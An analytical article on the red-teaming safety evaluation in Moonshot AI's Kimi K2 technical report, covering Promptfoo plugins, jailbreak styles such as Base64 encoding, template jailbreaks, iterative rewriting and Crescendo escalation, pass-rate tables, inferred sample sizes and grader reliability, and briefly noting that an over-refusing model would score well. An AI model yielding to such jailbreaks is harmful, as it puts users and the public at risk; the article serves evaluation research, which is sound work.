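# The Safety Evaluation in the Kimi K2 Technical Report

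## What did Moonshot test, and how?

Kimi K2 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot presents it as a model for agents, which are systems that plan over several steps, call software tools and act on the results. Its training included simulated tasks that drew on more than 3,000 real tools and over 20,000 synthetic ones. Moonshot released two versions together, Kimi-K2-Base and Kimi-K2-Instruct, and trained only the second to follow instructions.

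*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes a safety test of Kimi-K2-Instruct in section 4.3, which takes up about two of the twenty pages of main text. The test is a form of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output and count how often it does. Moonshot posted the report on the preprint server arXiv on 28 July 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a second version, marked as having "minor updates". The safety test's settings, conclusions and every figure in its results table are the same in both versions.

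### The safety training that came first

The technical report describes how Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to be safe in only a few lines. They are in section 3.2.1, part of the account of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for the good ones. Moonshot first wrote a set of seed prompts by hand, covering common kinds of risk such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Three models then worked in a loop. An attack model turned the seeds into prompts meant to draw out an unsafe answer, refining them over repeated rounds and using disguises such as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. The target model answered, and a judge model compared the exchange with a rubric for that task and labelled the attack a success or a failure.

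The subsection covers tasks with verifiable rewards, so the label presumably became the reward, though Bai and colleagues do not say so. They also do not give the number of seed prompts or name the attack and judge models. Safety comes up again in section 3.2.2, which describes a method in which Kimi K2 ranks pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. The method's aims include safety, helpfulness, creativity and factuality.

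This training loop is structured much like the test that followed it. In both, one model writes attacks and another judges the outcome, and one of the test's attack styles also refines a prompt repeatedly. The overlap is reasonable, since training should cover the attacks that users will actually try, but it makes a good result under that style weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### The steps of a Promptfoo test

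Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool from a company of the same name, to generate the attack prompts and analyse the answers. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, describes the usual process, in which an adversarial model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a third model, the grader, marks the answer as a pass or a fail.

The tester first chooses plugins, which are modules that each produce test prompts for one kind of harm or weakness, such as hate speech. Most plugins use a language model to write new prompts, but Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* shows that some take theirs from existing research datasets. Five of the plugins Moonshot chose use such datasets.

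The tester also chooses attack styles, which Promptfoo and Moonshot call "strategies". These determine how the request specified by the plugin is presented to the target. A single request for something forbidden can therefore produce several test cases, such as one in plain words, one in code, and one spread over a long conversation. The tool sends each one to the target and collects the answer.

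The grader then assesses each answer using the plugin's criteria and a description of the tested system's purpose. The tester can also add sample answers that should pass or fail. In the samples in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a plain refusal passes, while under the plugin for unsupervised contracts, an answer fails if it states that the model has signed a contract. A pass means that the answer met that plugin's standard, which does not always mean that the model refused to help with something dangerous. The passing rate is the percentage of test cases that pass.

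This is how the tool usually behaves, according to documentation from 2026. Moonshot's own account is much less detailed. It covers the plugins, the attack styles, the number and language of the prompts, and the manual review, but not which models wrote the attacks and graded the answers. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* lists GPT-5 as the default grader, but that model is newer than Moonshot's test, so the current default doesn't show which grader Moonshot used. The omission matters because Promptfoo warns that the choice of attack model is extremely important for the quality of a test.

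### What the prompts asked for

Moonshot used 47 plugins and sorted them into five harm groups.

| Harm group | Plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, graphic content |
| Criminal | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, copyright violations |
| Misinformation | 11 | Hallucination, excessive agency, political opinions |
| Privacy | 5 | Direct exposure of personal data, personal data obtained by social engineering |
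| Security | 11 | Malicious code, extraction of the system prompt, discovery of tools |

The groups are Promptfoo's own, and their names describe the contents only roughly. "Misinformation" is the most misleading name. Promptfoo's full heading is "Misinformation and Misuse", and besides false claims the group covers excessive agency (a model that takes too much initiative or misjudges its own capabilities), endorsement of a company's competitors, religious sensitivity and political opinions. A model can therefore fail here by volunteering a political view. "Security" includes DoNotAnswer, a general dataset of harmful questions, and "Criminal" includes both biological weapons and copyright. Since every plugin supplies only a handful of prompts, a group's passing rate is an average over very different behaviors, and a low rate in "Misinformation" does not necessarily mean that the model spreads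 more falsehoods.

Some of the plugins may also be unsuited to a bare language model. Several were designed for finished applications, in which the model is connected to a customer database or a set of tools. Promptfoo lists its security and access-control tests as not applicable to a foundation model (a general model tested on its own). Moonshot left out the most obvious cases, such as SQL injection attacks on databases, but the current documentation places twelve of its 47 plugins in that category (all five in the Privacy group and seven of the eleven in Security). A model without access to customer records has none to leak, so passing such a test means little.

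Bai and colleagues partly concede this, writing that some plugins involve the misuse of programming interfaces or calls to outside tools, and that such tests may have limited relevance for "base LLMs". The remark is odd in a report on a model built for calling tools. Moonshot most likely tested all the models as plain chat models with no tools attached, although this is not explicit in the settings.

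### How the prompts reached the model

The results table has five attack styles:

- Basic sends the plugin's prompt as it stands.
- Base64 rewrites the prompt in a standard encoding of letters, digits and a few symbols, in case a safety filter recognises only ordinary text.
- Prompt Injection wraps the prompt in a fixed template from a collection of known jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training.
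- Iterative Jailbreak has an attacking model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, with a judge model guiding each revision.
- Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates by degrees.

The settings table lists only four of these, omitting Base64. This looks like a mistake, since the results table gives a Base64 figure for every model in every harm group. The second version of the report still has the omission.

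The name "Prompt Injection" may also mislead. In computer security it usually means an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email, and this is among the more serious risks for an agent. Promptfoo's style of that name instead applied fixed templates, and the company later renamed it for that reason, according to its *Jailbreak Templates Strategy*. The templates date from 2022 and 2023. If Moonshot used the tool's standard version, as seems likely, its figures for this style measure how the models cope with old and widely known jailbreaks and are little guide to how they handle hidden instructions.

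Passing rates for Iterative Jailbreak and Crescendo should be read differently from the others because in these two styles the attacking model adapts to the target's answers. Each of the four models therefore faced its own version of the attack, whereas Basic, Base64 and Prompt Injection fix the prompt in advance, so a tester can give every model the same one. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, the iterative style by default makes many attempts and stops when one succeeds or its budget runs out, so a model passes only if it resists every attempt. Promptfoo estimates that Base64 and the fixed templates each raise the rate of successful attacks by 20–30%, compared with 60–80% for iterative rewriting and 70–90% for Crescendo, so one would expect passing rates to drop most under the last two.

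### Prompt counts, languages and human review

Moonshot paired every plugin with every attack style and generated three prompts for each pair. It first checked which pairs worked in Chinese as well as English, and for those it generated three prompts in each language. If Moonshot kept to this rule, it tested each model on between 705 and 1,410 cases. Each cell of the results table, which covers one harm group under one attack style, would then be based on between 15 cases (Privacy, in English only) and 66 (a group of eleven plugins, all in both languages). Promptfoo's current default is five tests per plugin.

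Bai and colleagues say they used three prompts because language models are random and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Sending one prompt several times would address this better, because it would show how much the answers vary. If Moonshot sent each of the three prompts only once, its results mix this variation with the effects of any differences between the prompts.

Testing in both English and Chinese is a strength of the design. Many models have weaker safeguards outside English, according to Promptfoo's documentation, and a Chinese model with many Chinese users needs testing in Chinese. Also according to that documentation, languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, often expose weaknesses that don't appear in English, but Moonshot tested none of these. Its results table also merges English and Chinese into one figure, so readers can't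 tell from it whether Kimi K2 was safer in one language than in the other.

People then reviewed the results. Moonshot reports several rounds of review, with the same reviewer judging all the cases in a given test set to keep the standard consistent. This is more than an automated run normally includes, and it should have caught some of the grader's cruder mistakes. Moonshot does not report how often a reviewer overruled the grader, so it is hard to say how much the review changed. Because only one person judged each test set, there is also no measure of how far two reviewers would have agreed. If each model had its own reviewer, part of the difference between the models could be a difference between the reviewers, whereas one person judging all four models' answers to the same prompts would have been equally strict with each model.

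### The models in the comparison

Moonshot ran the same test on three other open-weight models, listed in the results table as DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The first two are from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the third is from Alibaba. The table gives no date for DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear which release Moonshot tested. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, while Kimi K2 is not. For the capability tests elsewhere in the technical report, Moonshot ran every model without extended reasoning, and turned it off in Qwen3. The safety section doesn't say whether Moonshot did the same for Qwen3 there.

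Those capability tests also covered a wider range of models, including four that were not in the safety test. Bai and colleagues compared Kimi K2's scores in coding, mathematics and tool use with those of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all proprietary models from American developers.

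## What did the results show, and what did Moonshot conclude?

Moonshot reports its results as 100 passing rates, 25 for each model, and a higher figure is better.

| Harm group | Attack style | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Basic | 98.04 | 90.45 | 99.02 | 98.53 |
| Harmful | Base64 | 100 | 90.20 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful | Prompt Injection | 93.14 | 100 | 95.10 | 99.02 |
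| Harmful | Iterative Jailbreak | 92.16 | 66.67 | 72.55 | 74.51 |
| Harmful | Crescendo | 64.71 | 64.71 | 80.39 | 86.27 |
| Misinformation | Basic | 97.28 | 92.57 | 92.46 | 94.84 |
| Misinformation | Base64 | 98.48 | 90.48 | 96.83 | 93.65 |
| Misinformation | Prompt Injection | 98.39 | 86.51 | 93.65 | 93.65 |
| Misinformation | Iterative Jailbreak | 63.97 | 53.97 | 84.13 | 69.84 |
| Misinformation | Crescendo | 85.71 | 55.56 | 88.89 | 84.13 |
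| Privacy | Basic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Privacy | Base64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Privacy | Prompt Injection | 88.33 | 98.33 | 100 | 91.67 |
| Privacy | Iterative Jailbreak | 76.67 | 100 | 93.33 | 96.67 |
| Privacy | Crescendo | 96.67 | 100 | 96.67 | 100 |
| Criminal | Basic | 100 | 99.62 | 95.45 | 99.24 |
| Criminal | Base64 | 96.97 | 89.39 | 84.85 | 98.48 |
| Criminal | Prompt Injection | 75.76 | 91.67 | 69.70 | 98.47 |
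| Criminal | Iterative Jailbreak | 57.57 | 21.21 | 25.76 | 53.03 |
| Criminal | Crescendo | 56.06 | 31.81 | 42.42 | 59.09 |
| Security | Basic | 77.84 | 75.57 | 70.46 | 90.09 |
| Security | Base64 | 82.93 | 82.93 | 63.41 | 95.12 |
| Security | Prompt Injection | 87.80 | 97.56 | 65.85 | 84.13 |
| Security | Iterative Jailbreak | 43.90 | 60.97 | 43.90 | 78.04 |
| Security | Crescendo | 68.29 | 87.80 | 68.29 | 87.80 |

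Kimi K2's largest lead in the table was against Iterative Jailbreak attacks in the Harmful group. It passed 92.16% of these test cases, compared with 74.51% for Qwen3, 72.55% for DeepSeek-R1 and 66.67% for DeepSeek-V3. About one attack in thirteen succeeded against Kimi K2, while between a quarter and a third succeeded against the other three. Against Crescendo attacks in the same group, Kimi K2 passed 64.71%, level with DeepSeek-V3 and more than 21 points behind Qwen3.

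### Kimi K2's results by harm group

Kimi K2 passed between 97% and 100% of plain requests (the Basic tests) in four of the five groups, but only 77.84% in Security. All four models have their lowest Basic score in Security, even Qwen3 at 90.09%, so the prompts there are probably harder or the standard for passing stricter. Kimi K2's lowest score in the whole table is also in Security, 43.90% under Iterative Jailbreak, which means more than half of those attacks worked. The group is so mixed, though, that the score doesn't show how many of the failures were dangerous.

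Kimi K2's pass rate fell most sharply in the Criminal group, which includes chemical and biological weapons. It passed every plain request and 96.97% of those in Base64, but only 57.57% under Iterative Jailbreak and 56.06% under Crescendo, so a persistent attacker got a failing answer more than two times in five. The 75.76% pass rate under Prompt Injection deserves as much attention, because those jailbreaks were probably old and widely known, yet about a quarter still worked. On the same tests, Qwen3 passed 98.47% and DeepSeek-V3 passed 91.67%.

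In the Harmful group, Kimi K2 passed more than 92% of cases under every strategy except Crescendo, where its rate was much lower. In Misinformation, it has the best score of the four models under Basic, Base64 and Prompt Injection, but its rate drops to 85.71% under Crescendo and 63.97% under Iterative Jailbreak. All four models have their highest average in Privacy, where Kimi K2's average is the lowest of the four. Under Iterative Jailbreak, it passed 76.67% of the Privacy cases, while each of the other models passed more than 93%. This gap may mean little because these tests are poorly suited to a model on its own.

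### How the four models compare

Moonshot gives no averages. The following means are arithmetic from its table, with every cell counted equally.

| Unweighted mean | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 89.6 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| Misinformation | 88.8 | 75.8 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Privacy | 92.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Criminal | 77.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 81.7 |
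| Security | 72.2 | 81.0 | 62.4 | 87.0 |
| Basic | 94.6 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Base64 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt Injection | 88.7 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Iterative Jailbreak | 66.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Crescendo | 74.3 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| All 25 cells | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen3 comes first, five points ahead of Kimi K2, and the two DeepSeek models are about three points behind Kimi K2. Comparing the models cell by cell gives a similar ranking. Kimi K2 scored higher than Qwen3 in eight cells, lower in fourteen and the same in three. It scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 in thirteen cells, lower in eight and the same in four.

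Kimi K2 has the highest score outright in six cells: three in Misinformation, two in Criminal and one in Harmful. It has the lowest outright in three (Prompt Injection in Harmful and in Privacy, and Iterative Jailbreak in Privacy) and ties for lowest in another four, excluding the two Privacy rows where every model scored 100%. All seven of these low scores are under jailbreak strategies rather than Basic or Base64. Qwen3 has the highest score outright in seven cells and isn't last in any row where the models differ.

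The overall mean is only a rough summary. It gives the five Privacy plugins together as much weight as the eleven Criminal plugins, although weighting each group by its number of plugins does not change the order of the models (Qwen3 87.8, Kimi K2 82.7, DeepSeek-V3 78.7, DeepSeek-R1 78.4). It also hides large differences between models in individual groups. The two DeepSeek models have almost the same mean, but DeepSeek-V3 scores nearly 19 points higher in Security and DeepSeek-R1 about 15 points higher in Misinformation.

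A more serious problem is that a mean treats all failures as equally bad, so volunteering a political opinion lowers a model's score as much as helping with a weapon. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* instead describes a risk scale from 0 to 10 that combines the severity of a harm with how often attacks succeed and how easily a person could carry them out. In the company's examples, a system that produces self-harm content in 20% of attempts scores 7.44, while one that shows bias in hiring recommendations in 50% of attempts scores 5.65. Passing rates alone would rank the hiring system as the riskier of the two. For a whole system, the method starts from the worst vulnerability and adds points for other serious ones, so good results elsewhere can't cancel a bad one.

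On that approach, Kimi K2's results in the Criminal group would matter more than its overall result of 84.0. Moonshot could not have used the method in July 2025, because Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list risk scoring as a new feature in September 2025. Readers cannot apply it to the published table either, because Moonshot gives no results for individual plugins.

### The claim about complex attacks

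Moonshot draws four conclusions from the table in three short paragraphs. The first is favourable, that passing rates in "some complex cases" were relatively high compared with other models, "without targeted optimization for specific evaluation scenarios". The sentence doesn't name the model, but it must be about Kimi K2, because its one example is the Harmful group under Iterative Jailbreak.

The example is accurate, but it is the most favorable to Kimi K2 of those available. If the complex cases are the ten under the two adaptive styles, Iterative Jailbreak and Crescendo, Kimi K2 ranks first alone in two and last or joint last in five. Its mean over the ten is 70.6, compared with 78.9 for Qwen3, 69.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.3 for DeepSeek-V3. The conclusion that Kimi K2's rates were relatively high in some complex cases is therefore true, but its rates were relatively low in others.

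The phrase about targeted optimization presumably means that Moonshot did not tune Kimi K2 for this particular test, though the table can't confirm or refute that. However, Kimi K2's safety training had included attacks similar to Iterative Jailbreak. Under Iterative Jailbreak, Kimi K2 leads in Harmful and Criminal, the groups closest to the subjects of Moonshot's seed prompts. It comes third in Misinformation, last in Privacy and joint last in Security. These rankings are roughly what we would expect if the safety training carried over to similar subjects but not much further, though five rows are too few to establish that.

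### Base64 and Crescendo

*Kimi K2* states that passing rates under Base64 "generally approached or reached 100%", suggesting that encoding a prompt had little effect on the models' robustness. This description is too generous, because five of the 20 Base64 figures are below 90%, although seven are 100% and another five are at least 95%. Four of the weaker results are in or near the range of ordinary jailbreaks. In Security, DeepSeek-R1 passed 63.41% and both Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 passed 82.93%, while in Criminal, DeepSeek-R1 passed 84.85%.

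The inference about encoding is better supported than the description, because it depends on how Base64 pass rates compare with those for the same group's plain prompts, not with 100%. In Security, Kimi K2 did slightly better under Base64 than under Basic, so encoding can't explain its low score there. On average, Base64 changed the pass rates of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 by about one point up or down, and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by two and a half. The clearest exceptions were in the Criminal group, where both DeepSeek models lost more than ten points. Even where pass rates are high, a model may have passed because it couldn't decode the request, which would reflect limited ability rather than caution.

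Moonshot says that Crescendo, in contrast to Base64, caused a general drop in passing rates, "indicating stronger adversarial effectiveness". Crescendo is clearly more effective than Base64. Kimi K2's mean passing rate falls from 95.7 with Base64 to 74.3 with Crescendo, and DeepSeek-V3's falls from 90.6 to 68.0. But Moonshot doesn't mention that Iterative Jailbreak has a lower mean than Crescendo for all four models, including 66.9 for Kimi K2. In the 20 direct comparisons between Iterative Jailbreak and Crescendo, Iterative Jailbreak has the lower passing rate in 16, Crescendo in three, and one is a tie. This is the opposite of Promptfoo's general estimate, which rates Crescendo as slightly more effective.

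Two of the three exceptions belong to Kimi K2. The difference is under two points in Criminal but more than 27 in Harmful. Kimi K2's Harmful results suggest that Crescendo is the most concerning attack, but its results for the other four groups taken together, and the results for the other models, suggest that Iterative Jailbreak is.

### Attacks that did worse than plain prompts

Moonshot finally concludes that complex attacks do not always work better than basic prompts. It suggests that some prompts "may lose their intended meaning after multiple rounds of transformation", which would make the model's answers less meaningful. For example, enough rewriting could turn a request for something forbidden into a harmless one, and a model that answered it would pass the test without having resisted an attack.

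The observation is correct. Comparing each disguised attack with the plain prompts for the same model and harm group gives 80 pairs. In 15 of them, the model passed more often with the disguise, so the attack did worse than the plain prompts. For example, Kimi K2 passed 77.84% of plain Security prompts but 87.80% of those wrapped in jailbreak templates. DeepSeek-V3's passing rate rose from 75.57% to 97.56% in the same comparison.

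The explanation fits less well because eight of the 15 pairs involve Base64 and six involve Prompt Injection, neither of which normally rewrites a prompt over several rounds. Only one pair, DeepSeek-V3 under Crescendo in Security, involves a multi-round attack. A model might instead fail to decode Base64, or recognise a well-known template and become more careful. In rows where the rates differ by only a point or two, the difference may be due to chance.

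Loss of meaning could still have raised the passing rates under Iterative Jailbreak and Crescendo without pushing them above the rates for plain prompts. If so, some of those passes are not evidence of resistance, and the passing rates for intact attacks would be lower than the table shows. This would include Kimi K2's 92.16% in the Harmful group, which Moonshot chose as its example of a good result. Moonshot doesn't report how many prompts lost their meaning or whether its reviewers removed them.

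### No verdict on safety

Moonshot introduces the test as "a comprehensive safety evaluation", but it never states whether Kimi K2 is safe, or safer than the other three models. That restraint is fair, since Qwen3 has better results overall. Moonshot also set no pass mark, either for the whole test or for any harm group, so readers cannot tell whether it regarded 56.06% in Criminal under Crescendo as acceptable, or what result would have led it to delay the release. Promptfoo now suggests that developers set such a threshold, for example by blocking deployment when a system's risk score exceeds 7.

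In its discussion of the safety results, Moonshot also leaves out Kimi K2's weakest ones. The only individual result it mentions is the Harmful one in which Kimi K2 has its largest lead, and it doesn't explain the 43.90% in Security or the rates below 60% in Criminal. Moonshot covers capability results much more fully, in an appendix organized by subject. There it acknowledges, for instance, that Kimi K2 trails DeepSeek-V3 by about two points on two tests of reasoning over long texts.

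None of this appears later in the technical report either. Its general Limitations section covers excessively long outputs on hard reasoning tasks, incomplete tool calls, worse performance when tools are enabled unnecessarily, and weaker results when users ask for a complete software project in a single prompt. That section lists no safety weaknesses, and the Conclusions section doesn't mention safety. Moonshot comes closest to admitting a safety weakness in an appendix on the rubrics that Kimi K2 used to rank its own answers in training. It warns that the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because those rubrics discouraged disclaimers and hedging. This could be relevant to the Misinformation group, which tests for hallucination and overreliance, but Moonshot doesn't connect the two.

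## How much can the numbers bear?

*Kimi K2* reports every passing rate to two decimal places but never gives the number of test cases. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a three-point gap between two models is real or due to chance. However, they can work out most of the missing numbers from the decimals.

### Working out the sample sizes

A passing rate is the number of passes divided by the number of cases, so only a few small totals can produce a given percentage to two decimal places. Kimi K2's 92.16% in Harmful under Iterative Jailbreak is 47 out of 51. The other seven Harmful rates under the two adaptive styles, Iterative Jailbreak and Crescendo, also match whole numbers of passes out of 51. The same method gives a total for each of the other groups.

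| Harm group | Inferred cases per adaptive style | How Moonshot's prompt rule could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 51 | 8 plugins with 6 prompts, 1 with 3 |
| Criminal | 66 | 11 plugins with 6 prompts |
| Misinformation | 63 | 10 plugins with 6 prompts, 1 with 3 |
| Privacy | 30 | 5 plugins with 6 prompts |
| Security | 41 | 3 plugins with 6 prompts, 8 with 3, less one case |

These totals are inferred, but the evidence for them is good. Of the 40 rates under the two adaptive styles, 39 fit them, counting four that Moonshot seems to have truncated to two decimals instead of rounding. A random figure with two decimals would fit only about one time in a hundred. Multiples of these totals, such as 102 or 132, would fit equally well, but Moonshot's rule of three prompts per language allows at most 54 cases in Harmful and 66 in Criminal.

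Two of Kimi K2's Misinformation scores don't match a whole number of passes out of 63. One is 63.97% under Iterative Jailbreak, where 40 passes would give 63.49% and 41 would give 65.08%. It may be a typing error, since the neighbouring figure, for DeepSeek-V3, is 53.97%. The other is 98.48% under Base64.

The rates for Basic and Prompt Injection are harder to explain. Many of them are possible only with totals larger than the inferred numbers, roughly four times as large for Basic and twice as large for Prompt Injection, and the Basic rates in Security fit neither 41 nor 164. Default settings may be responsible. According to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*, the tool adds the plain prompts to every run unless the tester turns them off, so running each of the other four styles separately would produce four sets of plain prompts. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection Strategy* describes a setting that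 multiplies the number of jailbreak templates per prompt, and a value of two would double the total. Both explanations are guesses, and neither matches the rule that Moonshot states.

### How wide the margins are

A 95% Wilson interval is a range calculated so that, if a tester repeated the test many times with fresh prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true passing rate. For a passing rate p over n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

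(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

It works better than the simplest formula for small samples and for rates close to 100%, both of which are common in this table.

| Test | Model | Passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, Crescendo | Kimi K2 | 37 of 66 | 44–67% |
| Criminal, Crescendo | Qwen3 | 39 of 66 | 47–70% |
| Criminal, Iterative Jailbreak | Kimi K2 | 38 of 66 | 46–69% |
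| Criminal, Iterative Jailbreak | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 66 | 13–33% |
| Security, Iterative Jailbreak | Kimi K2 | 18 of 41 | 30–59% |
| Security, Iterative Jailbreak | Qwen3 | 32 of 41 | 63–88% |
| Harmful, Iterative Jailbreak | Kimi K2 | 47 of 51 | 81–97% |
| Harmful, Iterative Jailbreak | Qwen3 | 38 of 51 | 61–84% |

Qwen3's three-point lead over Kimi K2 in Criminal under Crescendo is a difference of two test cases, so it means little. Kimi K2 clearly leads DeepSeek-V3 in Criminal under Iterative Jailbreak, and it clearly trails Qwen3 in Security.

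Pooling all the cases under the two adaptive styles narrows the margins of error to about four points either way. Kimi K2 passed about 347 of 502 cases, or 69%, compared with 76% for Qwen3, 67% for DeepSeek-R1 and 58% for DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2 therefore did better than DeepSeek-V3 and probably somewhat worse than Qwen3, and its result was indistinguishable from DeepSeek-R1's.

These intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes that every case is independent. The 66 Criminal cases come from only 11 plugins, and a model that refuses one question about illegal drugs will probably refuse the next, so six similar prompts provide less information than six unrelated ones. If results within a plugin had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 66 cases would provide as much information as about 26 independent ones, and Kimi K2's interval under Crescendo would widen to about 38–73%. Comparing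 the models prompt by prompt would recover some precision where all four received identical prompts, but Moonshot hasn't published the individual results.

The problem is worst for the most serious harms. If the inferred totals are right, the plugin for chemical and biological weapons supplied six prompts per adaptive style. Even six passes out of six would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as 61%.

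In Moonshot's chosen example, Harmful under Iterative Jailbreak, chance alone would give Kimi K2 a lead over Qwen3 as large as the one reported about once in 120 comparisons, by a standard test for comparing two proportions. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if Moonshot had picked the cell before seeing the results. But the table has 25 cells, and across 25 independent comparisons of this kind, chance would produce at least one such lead about one time in five. The lead may well be real, especially as Kimi K2 also beat both DeepSeek models there, but the largest lead in a table usually overstates the true difference.

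Larger tests are feasible. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an unrelated model from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a safety test with 14,700 samples, 200 from each benchmark. With 200 independent cases, the margin of error is at most about seven points either way, compared with twelve for 66 cases.

### What a pass means

A larger sample would not correct any errors in the grading. Moonshot bases its verdicts on a model's judgements and a reviewer's, and recent research gives reasons to doubt the model's judgements.

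*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. The three general chat models tested were usually right when they flagged an answer as harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. A grader at the lower end would pass almost everything. A classifier built for the task caught 97% but also flagged some harmless answers. The same answers can therefore get very different passing rates from different graders.

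Adding a single refusal sentence before a harmful answer, without changing the rest, also reversed many of the chat models' verdicts. This could affect the comparison between models, because some hedge more than others. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with rubrics that discouraged disclaimers, so a grader might catch its harmful answers more readily than those of a model that opens with a warning. It is unknown whether this happened in Moonshot's test.

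Using the same grader for every model does not guarantee a correct ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based grader, succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied how graders cope with changes in the attack, the target model and the data, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance.

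Human review is the obvious remedy, and people can agree closely on this kind of judgement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three expert annotators, compared with around 80% for several open-source graders. Moonshot used only one reviewer per test set, so it has no comparable figure for agreement between reviewers.

Graders also need a description of what the system is for. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* names an under-specified purpose as the main cause of wrong flags. Unlike a customer-service bot, a general model has no obvious purpose that would settle whether it may express a political opinion or mention a competitor. Moonshot does not report what description, if any, it gave the grader.

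Under Iterative Jailbreak, a single failing verdict fails the whole case, so each added attempt is another chance for the grader to fail a safe model by mistake. Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* gives four attempts as the current default. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that gave only safe answers would fail about 19% of cases over four attempts.

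The number of attempts matters just as much for genuine failures. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 34% of the time in four independent attempts, and more than 99% of the time in fifty. Moonshot doesn't report how many attempts it allowed, so we don't know how much attacker effort the 92.16% passing rate reflects.

Chance also affects the scores. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines randomness in attacks, including Crescendo, and in graders. It cites earlier work showing that trivial changes in procedure can shift safety scores and that testers need several runs. The adaptive styles give each model its own prompts. Even Prompt Injection involves some chance, because the tool picks its templates at random and could give each model a different set unless the tester reused the same prompts.

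Finally, a model may pass because it didn't understand a prompt, such as an encoded or garbled one, rather than because it used good judgement. Moonshot could have checked this for Base64 by encoding harmless questions and seeing whether the models answered them. A model that refused everything would also do very well on most of these tests. Promptfoo's XSTest plugin, which uses words with both harmful and harmless meanings, could help reveal excessive caution, but Moonshot did not select it.

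### The limitations Moonshot admits

One of the two limitations Moonshot acknowledges is that the results "inevitably contain a degree of subjectivity" because people reviewed them. This is true, but the emphasis is misplaced, because human review is the part of the process most likely to correct errors, and *Kimi K2* contains no comparable warning about the automatic grader.

The other is that tool-related plugins have limited relevance to "base LLMs". Moonshot presumably means models running without tools, since it tested Kimi-K2-Instruct, not Kimi-K2-Base. The point is fair as a description of the test.

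Moonshot apparently did not test whether Kimi K2 would misuse its tools, although some other developers have run such tests. It already had a working setup in which the model could act, because it had measured Kimi K2's abilities as an agent. In one coding test, the model used a command line and a file editor and on its first attempt fixed 65.8% of the real software faults it was given. The limitation therefore comes from how Moonshot ran the safety evaluation rather than from the kind of model it tested.

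The concession also affects the ranking. Most of Qwen3's lead over Kimi K2 comes from the Privacy and Security groups, which contain all the plugins that Promptfoo considers unsuitable for a model on its own. Without these two groups, Qwen3's mean is 86.9 and Kimi K2's is 85.2, so the gap shrinks from five points to less than two. DeepSeek-R1 follows with 81.4 and DeepSeek-V3 with 75.0.

### What a replicator would need

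Anyone can download Promptfoo and the four models, but that is not enough to repeat Moonshot's test. *Kimi K2* omits the following:

- **The attacker and grader models.** *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on *K2-V2*'s successor, names its grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, and gives the number of scored samples for each model, 16,458.
- **The version of Promptfoo and its settings.** The tool's plugins, templates and defaults change over time, and the number of attempts under Iterative Jailbreak is adjustable.
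- **The system prompt.** These are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and they can make it more or less cautious. The plugin that tries to extract the system prompt makes little sense without one.
- **The sampling settings.** These control how random the answers are and how long they can be. For its capability tests, Moonshot reports a limit of 8,192 tokens on most answers and averages some scores over repeated runs, including 64 for one mathematics competition. It gives no such details for safety.
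- **The form of access.** A company's hosted service may add filters that the downloaded weights don't have. If Moonshot tested any of the models through such a service, the results may not apply to a copy on someone's own computer.
- **Reviewer agreement.** A second reviewer for even a sample of the cases would have been enough to measure it.
- **Separate English and Chinese results.** A combined rate of 75% could mean 75% in both languages, or 95% in one and 55% in the other.
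- **The transcripts.** With the prompts and answers, outsiders could apply their own grader, remove garbled prompts and count failures by plugin. Moonshot would have reason to withhold successful attacks involving weapons, but could have released the rest or shared the full set with trusted researchers.

Most of these details would fit on half a page.

### What a quick scan can still show

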